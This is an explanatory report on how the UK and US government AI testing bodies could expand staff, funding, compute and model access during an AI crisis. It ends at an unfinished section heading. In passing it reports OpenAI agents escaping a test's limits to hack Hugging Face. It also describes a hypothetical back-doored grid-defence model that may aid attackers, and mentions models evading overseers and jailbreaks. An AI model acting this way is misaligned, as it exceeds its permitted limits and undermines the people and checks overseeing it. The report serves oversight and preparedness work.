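# How small government AI technical bodies could expand in a crisis

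## What these bodies do and what a surge means

An AI technical body is a government unit that tests advanced AI systems and advises ministers or agencies on them, usually without any power to regulate. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The British and American bodies are small, but they provide much of their governments' ability to find out what a new AI model can do. Both plan their work around companies' planned model releases. A serious accident or attack involving AI would bring them far more work within days, and a government that wants good answers that quickly has to decide beforehand where the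 extra people and equipment will come from.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It was meant to give ministers their own scientific understanding of the most capable models, so that they would not depend on what the developers chose to tell them. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" to show that the institute would concentrate on crime and national security (weapons, cyber attacks, fraud) and move away from questions of bias and free speech.

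On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the institute had been based since it began, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute's web pages still carry the old department's name. Under the changes, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a new agency in the Cabinet Office family also takes over the Government Recruitment Service and Security Vetting. The institute is now close to two services it would need for a fast expansion, but it is unclear whether this will make either of them quicker.

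On an ordinary day, staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They might have a model try to break into a mock computer network, count how often it succeeds, and compare its score with earlier models' scores. They also attack the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with something dangerous. The AI Security Institute does this before and after a model's release, and its research ranges from cyber misuse to whether a model could copy itself or evade the people overseeing it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities.

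Building the tests takes up much of the remaining time. The AI Security Institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Outsiders who already know the software can start work sooner in a surge. In 2026 the institute also compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, which run only on their makers' terms. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

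The institute also briefs officials in Britain and in allied governments. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who had been both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, left those full-time posts at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

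### The US centre and its three names

The American body also dates from November 2023. The Biden administration announced it at the Bletchley summit as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Developers agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily.

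In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Explaining the change in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be held back. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, read the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Carvao found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since the centre was to hold companies to national security standards without limiting them by standards.

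The centre got its present name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The duties on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden back doors, and works on methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the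 intelligence agencies. Because the evaluations it leads are unclassified, another body may take the lead in a crisis once the evidence is secret.

The centre's place in the chain of command is less settled than its list of duties suggests. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader. One director lasted days in April 2026 and the next a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics quoted in the report fear political interference with findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence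 and money. The first practical worry for surge planning is who has the authority to call in help, which is currently hard to tell from outside.

### What neither body can do

Neither body can compel a company to cooperate. UK AISI relies on the goodwill of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation would change this. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute said it had no wish to mandate requirements and offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards.

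CAISSI's agreements are voluntary too, as is the White House's wider process for vetting new models, whose terms the administration has shared only with participating companies (Fortune, 2026). Other parts of the US government can compel companies to act. A rare Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to revoke access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A plan that depends on a company handing over its records should therefore name the official who could order the company to do so, and specify what the testers will do if no such official exists.

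### Surge capacity and its four parts

Surge capacity is the amount of skilled work a body can add to its normal output within days or weeks. It has four parts, which behave differently.

The people needed in a surge are engineers who can run tests and interpret the results, specialists in the field at risk (such as virologists or experts in industrial control systems), and managers to direct them. Money pays for people and equipment. A finance ministry can promise it in an afternoon, but engineers still have to be hired and vetted before they can start work. Compute is the processing power needed to run AI models, mostly on specialised chips. Access means access to the model concerned, and the level can vary. With an ordinary customer account, a tester can ask the model questions. Deeper access might include a version with the safeguards switched off, records of what the model did during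 the incident, or time with the engineers who trained it.

The scarcest of the four parts limits how many evaluations a body can run. Suppose that in a given week it has staff for ten evaluations, money for thirty and chips for twenty, but the developer will open the model for only two. The body can run only two, even if it doubles its staff. If it persuades the developer to open the model fully, it can run ten, and staff then become the limit. The four parts can substitute for one another a little, since money buys people and chips after a delay, but money cannot buy access from a company or government that has decided to refuse.

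UK AISI briefly faced this problem in September 2026, when, Politico reported, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If one of those models had been at the centre of an emergency during that time, the institute could not have tested it, even with a hundred borrowed experts or the further £120 million the government promised in October, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

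Access is not a constraint for some models. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with downloadable weights, the American centre could assess it without an agreement with anyone. Staff or compute is more likely to be the constraint for open-weight models, so a surge plan written for closed models may fail for open-weight ones, and vice versa.

### What a crisis would ask

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what the government made of the incident, whether the reporting rules were adequate, and what confidence it had in developers'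 own safety testing, and she wanted answers within two weeks. A minister can draft some of that reply from policy papers, but the rest needs a technical body, whose work would fall roughly into four jobs.

The staff would have to work out what the model did from logs of its instructions, its actions and the network traffic around it. These logs usually belong to the developer. The staff would have to separate what the model did unprompted from what a user told it to do and from faults in the set-up.

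They would then have to judge whether other models can do the same, which takes a lot of labour. Models do not behave identically on every run, so each test has to be run many times. If a model shows the dangerous behaviour in none of 20 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without the behaviour, or about 3,000 runs for ten models. Someone also has to check that the recreated situation is close enough to the real one for the results to be meaningful.

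Meanwhile, officials will want advice on containment, including whether to ask for the model's withdrawal, cut off its access to certain tools, or warn the owners of systems it could attack. Withdrawal is hardly an option for an open-weight model, because people will already have downloaded copies.

Leaders also need briefing, often before the other work is finished. UK AISI's directors briefed the Prime Minister in November 2026. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) reached him on a Sunday. He read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), and the Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he had asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. The directors warned that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, and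 twice told him how uncertain this was. The letter is a good model of a short brief, but it covered a trend that the institute had studied for three years, so it is weak evidence of how fast the same people could explain an incident that had begun a few days earlier.

Planned testing is easier than testing in a crisis in nearly every respect. The developer and the testers know the release date, at least roughly, and have agreed the terms of access. The tests already exist, or there is time to write them, and a manager can keep the right specialist free. If the work runs late, the testers can drop a lower-priority test. In a crisis, the testers have no advance notice, the relevant test may not exist, and the specialist who can best read the logs is also the one the minister wants in meetings. The planned work also continues, because companies keep releasing models.

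### Expand in a crisis, or simply be bigger

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the problem. It defines preparedness as a government's capacity to spot and prepare for urgent AI threats to national security, and examines how the US government would cope with three of them: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users getting round a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. Drawing on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, it makes ten recommendations, including a staffed hotline, inspectors inside AI companies, an emergency response unit, regular drills and a clearer division of duties between agencies. Most of these concern noticing an emergency and deciding who is in charge. Surge capacity is the narrower matter of who does the work once an emergency has been identified, especially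 in the second week, when the first team is tired and there are many more questions to answer.

The case for relying on a surge is based on cost and expertise. AI specialists are expensive, and governments pay them less than companies do. A government that employs enough of them for a crisis must also pay them through many quiet months. The people with the most current knowledge of a model work at the company that built it, and an expert who leaves industry for a permanent government post begins to lose touch with current methods. The expertise needed also changes, so a body that hired for cyber attacks may face a question about pathogens. On this argument, a government does better with a modest permanent core and a way to call in whichever experts an emergency requires.

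The rival view is that these bodies are too small, and that talk of surging distracts from that problem. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and even OpenAI, whose models it tests, has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. A surge also depends on the permanent staff, because outside experts arrive without knowing the tools, the files or the people in other ministries, and the staff must stop their own work to show them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think highly of UK AISI, still warn it against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

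The objection is hard to answer for the American centre, which has a small budget and no permanent director, because thirty volunteers would have few people to report to. It is weaker in Britain, where the institute is larger, its budget is growing, and an outside expert could join an existing team.

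## Counting the staff and money available now

Before adding people to a body, a planner has to know who already works there. The most useful record lists each person's specialism, employer, contract end date, weekly hours and level of security clearance (official permission to see classified information). A second list separates money the body has already committed from money its director could redirect this month. Only the body can draw up these lists properly, because outsiders have to rely on published figures, which count different things and go out of date quickly.

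### The UK AI Security Institute

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute claimed "100+ technical staff" on its website and mentioned its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported roughly 100 employees. If the whole workforce were 100, including those other teams, there would be fewer than 100 technical staff.

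The newspaper may have rounded, or mistaken the technical staff for the total staff. The two counts may also cover different people. UK AISI takes some people on secondment (lent by another employer for a fixed time), and they can be on the staff without being employees. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the ratio of technical to support staff at bodies like UK AISI at between six and ten to one. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would have 10 to 17 support staff, for a total of 110 to 117 before counting the policy team. Until UK AISI publishes a breakdown, it is reasonable to assume about 100 technical staff and a total somewhat above 110.

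Parliamentary answers are of limited help. In February 2024 a minister, Saqib Bhatti, told MPs that the department's AI policy directorate and the institute together had roughly 200 officials, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes such answers. That total includes people who write regulation or deal with foreign governments as well as people who test models, and it is nearly three years old. Departmental accounts may not show the institute's pay bill separately, because the institute has always been one unit in a much larger ministry.

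An older answer on Parallel Parliament is more useful for surge planning. It put the number of researchers at 14 in the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was set up in June 2023 and later became UK AISI. Growth from 14 researchers to about 100 technical staff by mid-2026 is fewer than three extra people a month, though this rate is approximate because the two categories may not be quite the same. UK AISI grew at this pace with the Prime Minister's backing and plenty of money. At the same pace, ordinary recruitment would add only a handful of people during an emergency lasting several weeks.

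The institute's regular funding is £66 million per financial year. The New York Times gives a figure of £360 million without stating a period. That is about five and a half years of funding at £66 million a year, so it must be a total over several years. The additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also seems to be a total, because the announcement specifies "per year" for the £10 million it promises for research on AI and jobs but not for the institute's money. Adding the £120 million to the £66 million would exaggerate the annual budget.

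Pay takes up less of the budget than an outsider might expect. The AI Security Institute's job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), published in August, lists the institute's full pay scale, which has five levels from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and the other £70,395 is a "technical allowance" on which the employer pays no pension contribution. If the average technical employee earns £105,000, the middle of the range, each costs about £140,000 a year with pension and payroll tax. A hundred of them would cost £14 million, or a little over a fifth of the regular budget.

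The rest has to cover other staff, research grants, computing and outside contracts, and much of it may already be committed. Even so, UK AISI could probably pay for more engineers than it has. Finding people who will accept the pay is probably harder. The £145,000 ceiling applies to everyone except senior leaders, and The New York Times found that many staff had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some of them described the job as a government "tour of duty". The appeal to public service has attracted very good people, but people who see the job this way expect to leave, so a count of staff should include their expected leaving dates.

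### The US centre

Congress gives the American centre much less. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP describes the 2026 sum as "up to" $10 million, so the actual amount may be lower. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends to US agencies for technology projects. With the loan, it had about $15 million in 2026.

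The loan is of limited use for a surge. IFP notes that it was meant chiefly for building tools to evaluate models and best practices for managing their risks, a narrower purpose than the centre's present duties. Fiscal year 2026 also ended on 30 September. Unless some of the loan is unspent or Congress approves one of the increases now under discussion, a planner in December 2026 should plan on having $10 million.

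Press comparisons with Britain differ mainly in whether they count the loan. ABC News carried the estimate that the centre gets about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in July, puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, UK AISI's £66 million is $88 million, which is nearly nine times the centre's $10 million without the loan and just under six times its $15 million with the loan.

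Transformer gives no headcount for the American centre but reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. If UK AISI has between 100 and 117 people, the American centre has fewer than 33 to 39. IFP's cost estimates offer a rough check. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each employee, to cover a $195,200 salary and associated costs. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads, then 18 per cent of the new total for contracts and computing, which brings the cost to about $454,000 per person. At that rate, $15 million supports 33 people, which fits the ratio well, and $10 million supports 22.

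About thirty staff is therefore a fair estimate for mid-2026. The number may have fallen since, because ABC News reported in November that the centre had "experienced departures", without saying how many. IFP wants a far larger budget for the centre, so it has a reason to stress how little the current one buys, but its salary assumption is ordinary, at the top of the standard federal pay scale for Washington in 2025.

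That salary is almost exactly equal, in dollars, to the £145,000 that UK AISI can offer an experienced engineer, although IFP points out that special hiring powers allow the American centre to pay senior researchers more. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He too wanted to bring people in for "tours of duty".

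Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. In a group of about thirty, much of that strength can depend on a few people, and one resignation may remove a skill that nobody else has.

The American centre's output is harder to judge. Transformer compared the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and found that the companies credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. This is some evidence that the centre's smaller staff produces less, but it may have reported findings that the companies did not credit. Outsiders cannot check because the administration stopped the centre in June from publishing its own assessments.

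### Who is in charge of the US centre

A count of staff also has to record who can give them orders, which changed repeatedly at the American centre during 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting director while continuing to run NIST.

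Two White House officials also help run the centre. The news site The Information reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, about six months earlier to co-manage it. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to the summary in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The same month, President Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government.

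A White House official told The Information that the move would address coordination problems between the White House and the Commerce Department. Transformer's reporting partly supports this. It found that the centre had only a peripheral role in the decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, even though Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the technology could do and the centre appears to have tested the model involved. Staff who work closer to such decisions might have more influence on them.

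This informal arrangement has two drawbacks in a surge. If the centre has about thirty people, three senior officials are a tenth of its staff, and probably the ones who would supervise newcomers. The reports also don't describe any transfer of the centre's budget or hiring powers, so Kratsios or Cairncross could ask for twenty extra testers whom only the Commerce Department could hire and pay. A plan should name the official who approves extra staff and get that person's agreement in advance.

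### The figures side by side

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (AI Security Institute, mid-2026); roughly 100 employees (The New York Times, May 2026) | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff (Transformer, July 2026) |
| Regular funding | £66m a year (AI Security Institute, mid-2026) | $10m a year (ABC News, November 2026) |
| Other funding | £120m, probably over several years (HM Treasury, October 2026) | $10m loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 (IFP, 2026) |
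| Top ordinary salary | £145,000 (AI Security Institute, August 2026) | $195,200 (IFP, using 2025 rates) |
| Leadership | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, November 2026) | Acting director, Arvind Raman (Bennet, July 2026) |

Anyone hoping for foreign help should fill in the same rows for the EU AI Office and for the institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India and Australia. The New York Times mentions most of these countries' institutes but gives no staff numbers or budgets. Australia's institute opened only this year, so its planned size may be well above its actual size. The EU AI Office enforces legislation as well as studying models, so its staff total will include lawyers and policy officials who could not run a test.

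### Permanent staff, temporary staff and people on loan

Neither British nor American figures show how many of the staff are permanent. UK AISI distinguishes in its adverts between direct employees and people who join in other ways, such as secondment, but does not say how many there are of each. In December 2025 an MP asked how many civil servants in the institute's department were on temporary contracts and how many were consultants. The minister, Ian Murray, pointed to quarterly national statistics for the temporary staff, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). Department-wide figures cannot show how many of the institute's own staff are temporary. Neither Transformer nor IFP breaks down the American centre's staff by contract type.

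The split matters because these groups differ in how long they can stay and what work they can do in an emergency. A permanent employee can work on the incident for as long as it lasts. Someone on a fixed-term contract may be due to leave in the middle of it. A secondee's home employer may want the person back, especially if it is an intelligence agency or a company dealing with the same crisis. Contractors can do only the work their contract covers, and changing a contract takes time. A director can get this information from personnel records in an afternoon. The planner should ask for a list of names and end dates, since a percentage would not show that, for example, both of the body's virologists leave in March.

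### Why the headcount overstates what a body can do

Even an accurate headcount is a poor guide to how many people could work on a particular emergency. An imaginary body with 100 posts illustrates how quickly the number shrinks.

Some of the posts will be empty. The British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a separate unit that builds software for public services, had agreed funding for 70 full-time staff but employed the equivalent of 43 in September 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It was a new team and still recruiting, so an established body would probably have a smaller shortfall. Tours of duty, though, keep creating vacancies. If people in the imaginary body stay for two years and each post then takes four months to fill, every post is empty for four months in 28, so on average 14 of the 100 are vacant. If newcomers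 also need three months to learn the tools and the files, another 11 posts hold someone who can't yet help much in an emergency, which leaves 75 experienced people.

Reorganisation can make turnover worse, because staff who are unsure where they will work next year are more likely to consider other jobs. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, warned after the July changes that breaking up a department causes a lot of uncertainty for its civil servants.

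The 75 include managers, policy officials and support staff. About 65 are technical, assuming the more generous end of IFP's ratio, ten technical staff to each support worker, and allowing for a few policy officials. The others still matter a great deal because they brief ministers, keep talks with the companies going and answer requests from Parliament, which would arrive daily in a crisis. UK AISI may already be short of these staff. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had left a July request to meet the committee unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs were away. This is only weak evidence of a shortage, since summer holidays and the move between ministries could account for much of the delay.

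Some people on the list may also work only part time for the body. According to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung, UK AISI's vice-chair, is also security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Each organisation's chart would show Leung as one person. To avoid counting such people two or three times, planners use full-time equivalents, where one unit is one person's full-time work for a year. Someone who works for the body one day a week counts as 0.2.

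Specialisation usually reduces the number of available staff the most. UK AISI lists seven research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control, autonomy, human influence and the resilience of society. If the imaginary body spread its 65 technical people evenly over seven areas, each would have about nine. A psychologist who studies how chatbots change political opinions cannot take over the analysis of an attack on a power company's network. The true number is somewhat higher, because engineers who run tests can often move between subjects. A planner should mark on the list who could move.

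Other new public bodies may compete with UK AISI for specialists. The October announcement that gave UK AISI its extra £120 million also set aside £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both could eventually lend staff to UK AISI, though probably not in their first year, when they will be filling their own vacancies.

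Security clearance reduces the number again. UK AISI makes appointment conditional on Security Check clearance, for which a candidate should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, and some of its posts need a higher level. An incident involving a hostile state may produce evidence that only people with the higher level can read. If three of the nine specialists lack it, a body with 100 posts has only six specialists who can examine that evidence. CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations, so a planner there has even less reason to assume that the specialists needed already have the necessary clearance.

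## Estimating how much crisis work the staff can absorb

To find out whether a body has enough staff for a crisis, a planner has to compare its staff list with the people the crisis would require. The planner can estimate that demand by breaking the government's questions into tasks and recording, for each task, the skill it takes, how many people must do it at once, how many hours a day it must run and for how many days. The planner should also record anything the task needs from outside the body, such as a company's logs or a minister's approval, because extra staff cannot supply those.

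### The skills a crisis needs

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), provides a useful starting list. It sorts AI security experts into eight categories and outlines seven hypothetical crises, including the theft of a model that can design pathogens and a military warning system that raises false alarms. It also names the skills each crisis would require, and counting how often each skill appears gives a rough order of priority.

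| Skill category | Typical crisis work | Crises that need it, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Testing what a model can do and tracing harmful behaviour to its cause | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Examining a model's internal workings and containing it | 6 |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Watching a live system, rolling it back or shutting it down | 4 |
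| Multi-agent interactions | Working out how several AI systems affect one another | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Removing back doors and protecting a model from theft | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Finding out where data came from and whether someone corrupted it | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking a model's controls against published standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security | Stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards | 0 |

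All seven crises need model evaluators, so a body that cannot predict its next emergency should keep most of its staffing depth in evaluation. The zero in the last row looks like an oversight, because one of the seven crises begins when an attacker jailbreaks a model (gets round its safeguards). A real dispute in June 2026 also began with a jailbreak. An appendix to the LawAI report adds a ninth category, security engineering, for people who protect data centres and stored models. These lists are expert judgements about events that have not happened, so they work better as a checklist than as a forecast.

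The AI specialists would work with people from the affected field, such as biologists or network defenders. LawAI's interviewees said that very few people have deep knowledge of both AI and a second field, and that two groups of specialists usually need longer than a crisis lasts to learn each other's technical language. If a body has one or two people who know both fields, the planner should assign them to the joint teams before filling any other post.

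### A worked example: a suspect AI system on the power grid

In one of LawAI's two longest scenarios, the non-profit organisations that run regional electricity grids in the United States have installed an AI model to detect and block cyber attacks. Operators notice small, unexplained changes in power flows, but the model reports no problems. It has also stopped flagging a kind of probe that it used to catch. The week before, a foreign power with a history of building cyberweapons invaded an American ally. The operators suspect that the model has a back door, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal switches on. The model may be helping the attackers, but if the operators switch it off, they go back to separate older systems and lose their shared view of the grid when they most need it.

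The federal government forms a task force and brings in AI experts. The task force would probably include the FBI, the Department of Energy, the American AI centre and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power plants, banks and other critical infrastructure. LawAI describes the experts' tasks but doesn't say how many staff they would need or how long they would take, so the last two columns of this table are assumptions chosen to show the method.

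| Task | Main skill | Assumed cover | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the live system and advise control rooms on override and shutdown | Engineering and monitoring | Day and night, weeks 1 to 4 | 5 |
| Search the logs for tampering and rule out an insider | Data forensics | Day and night, weeks 1 and 2 | 5 |
| Test the model for a back door and its trigger | Model evaluation | Day and night, weeks 1 to 4 | 5 |
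| Look for the back door in the model's internal workings | Foundational research | Office hours, weeks 1 to 4 | 2 |
| Trace who built, trained and installed the model | Data forensics | Office hours, weeks 1 to 4 | 2 |
| Write checks that other infrastructure operators can run | Adversarial defence | Office hours, weeks 2 to 4 | 2 |
| Plan a replacement system | Engineering and monitoring | Office hours, weeks 3 and 4 | 1 |

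On these assumptions the work takes 19 people in the first week, 21 in the second and 17 after that. The peak is 21 per cent of a technical staff of 100, or 70 per cent of a staff of 30. LawAI would also want specialists in how AI systems interact. The table leaves them out because only one system is under suspicion at the start. Demand would rise again if the checks found the same back door in other systems.

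### Covering a job day and night

Round-the-clock cover accounts for most of the total. A seat is a job that somebody must be doing at every hour. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours per person a seat takes 4.2 people, before allowing for handovers or absence. Eight-hour shifts mean 21 handovers a week, and if two people overlap for half an hour at each, the seat needs 178.5 hours of work. If leave and sickness take a tenth of everyone's time, each person supplies 36 hours a week, so the seat takes just under five people.

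Three seats therefore take 13 to 15 people, not counting the people needed for office-hours work. That is about 15 per cent of a technical staff of 100 but nearly half of a staff of 30. If people work 60 hours a week for a while, nine can hold all three seats. A director might accept that for the first week, but in this example the second week is busier, and tired people make mistakes when reading logs.

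The body would need fewer people if it ran night shifts only for the seats that require them. A seat needs night cover if someone outside the body, such as an operator in a grid control room, could act on its answers during the night. A model test can often run unattended overnight, and an evaluator can read the results in the morning. A seat open for 12 hours a day, seven days a week, needs about two and a half people. If both the log search and the model testing moved to those hours, the peak would fall from 21 people to 16.

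Task durations are harder to estimate than shifts. The New York Times reported that a team at UK AISI took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026. Measuring the most a model can do takes longer. IFP points out that evaluators have to try different set-ups, then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. A body that records the staff hours spent on each ordinary evaluation will have much better figures for its plan than any outsider can offer.

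### When only one team can do the work

A technical body can estimate its crisis capacity better by checking each skill separately than by taking a percentage of total staff, because not everyone can fill every seat. For each skill, the number of people needed is five times the number of round-the-clock seats, plus the number of office-hours posts. The body can compare this with the number of people who have the skill, counting anyone with two skills under only one, because they cannot do both jobs at once.

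The imaginary body with 100 posts in the previous section had about nine technical people in each specialism, of whom six had the higher security clearance. Suppose data forensics is one of its specialisms. The grid crisis needs seven forensic specialists, five to search the logs and two to trace the model's origins. The body has enough if the evidence is unclassified but is one person short if it is secret, even though dozens of its other staff are free. In either case, it could not staff a second round-the-clock forensic seat.

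The American centre would have less spare capacity. According to LawAI, the centre's technical staff cover machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. If about thirty people are divided evenly among those fields, only the 20 in machine learning and cybersecurity would know much about a cyber attack on an AI system, and the crisis would require 21 in its second week.

Ordinary testing would largely stop. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026), an average of more than one a month since its founding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it also had agreements to test models from five developers before release. Companies set their own release dates, so a pre-release test that the centre postpones may never happen. Long-term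 research can wait more easily, and so can repeat tests of open-weight models, which will still be available in a month. Before a crisis, a director should decide the order in which work would stop, while there is time to discuss it with the teams affected.

### Mythos, April 2026

Such estimates can be compared with what happened in three events in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The main test in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model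 to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Six days understates the work involved, because the institute had been building cyber tests since 2023. The work may also have begun before the announcement, since the law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that the institute had early access to the model. Ten attempts are too few to show how often the model would succeed, since three successes in ten fit a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The episode is good evidence that a team with the model and a finished test can tell ministers within days whether a danger is real, but it would take longer in a crisis that needed a new test.

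Washington had technical staff too. The American centre, then called CAISI, was reportedly testing Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it. IFP says the White House hastily set up an interagency task force while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Yet CAISI already led a standing group on AI testing and national security, the TRAINS Taskforce, which had members from more than ten agencies by May, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

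CISA, whose job is to warn infrastructure companies about such threats, had no access two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. It got full access only in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), and even then the White House had not told it clearly how to use the model. Staffing may have played some part, since CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get access. More testers at CAISI would not have given CISA the model, so access and coordination look like the main limits.

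In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, which the April version had not finished, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If an emergency elsewhere had occupied the cyber team for those weeks, ministers would still have been relying on the April result.

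The retest is also evidence against IFP's expectation that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. Mythos completed both of the institute's simulated attacks within about five weeks of its announcement. In February the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and Mythos exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, capabilities would grow by more than a fifth during a six-week pause in testing.

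### The export-control decision, June 2026

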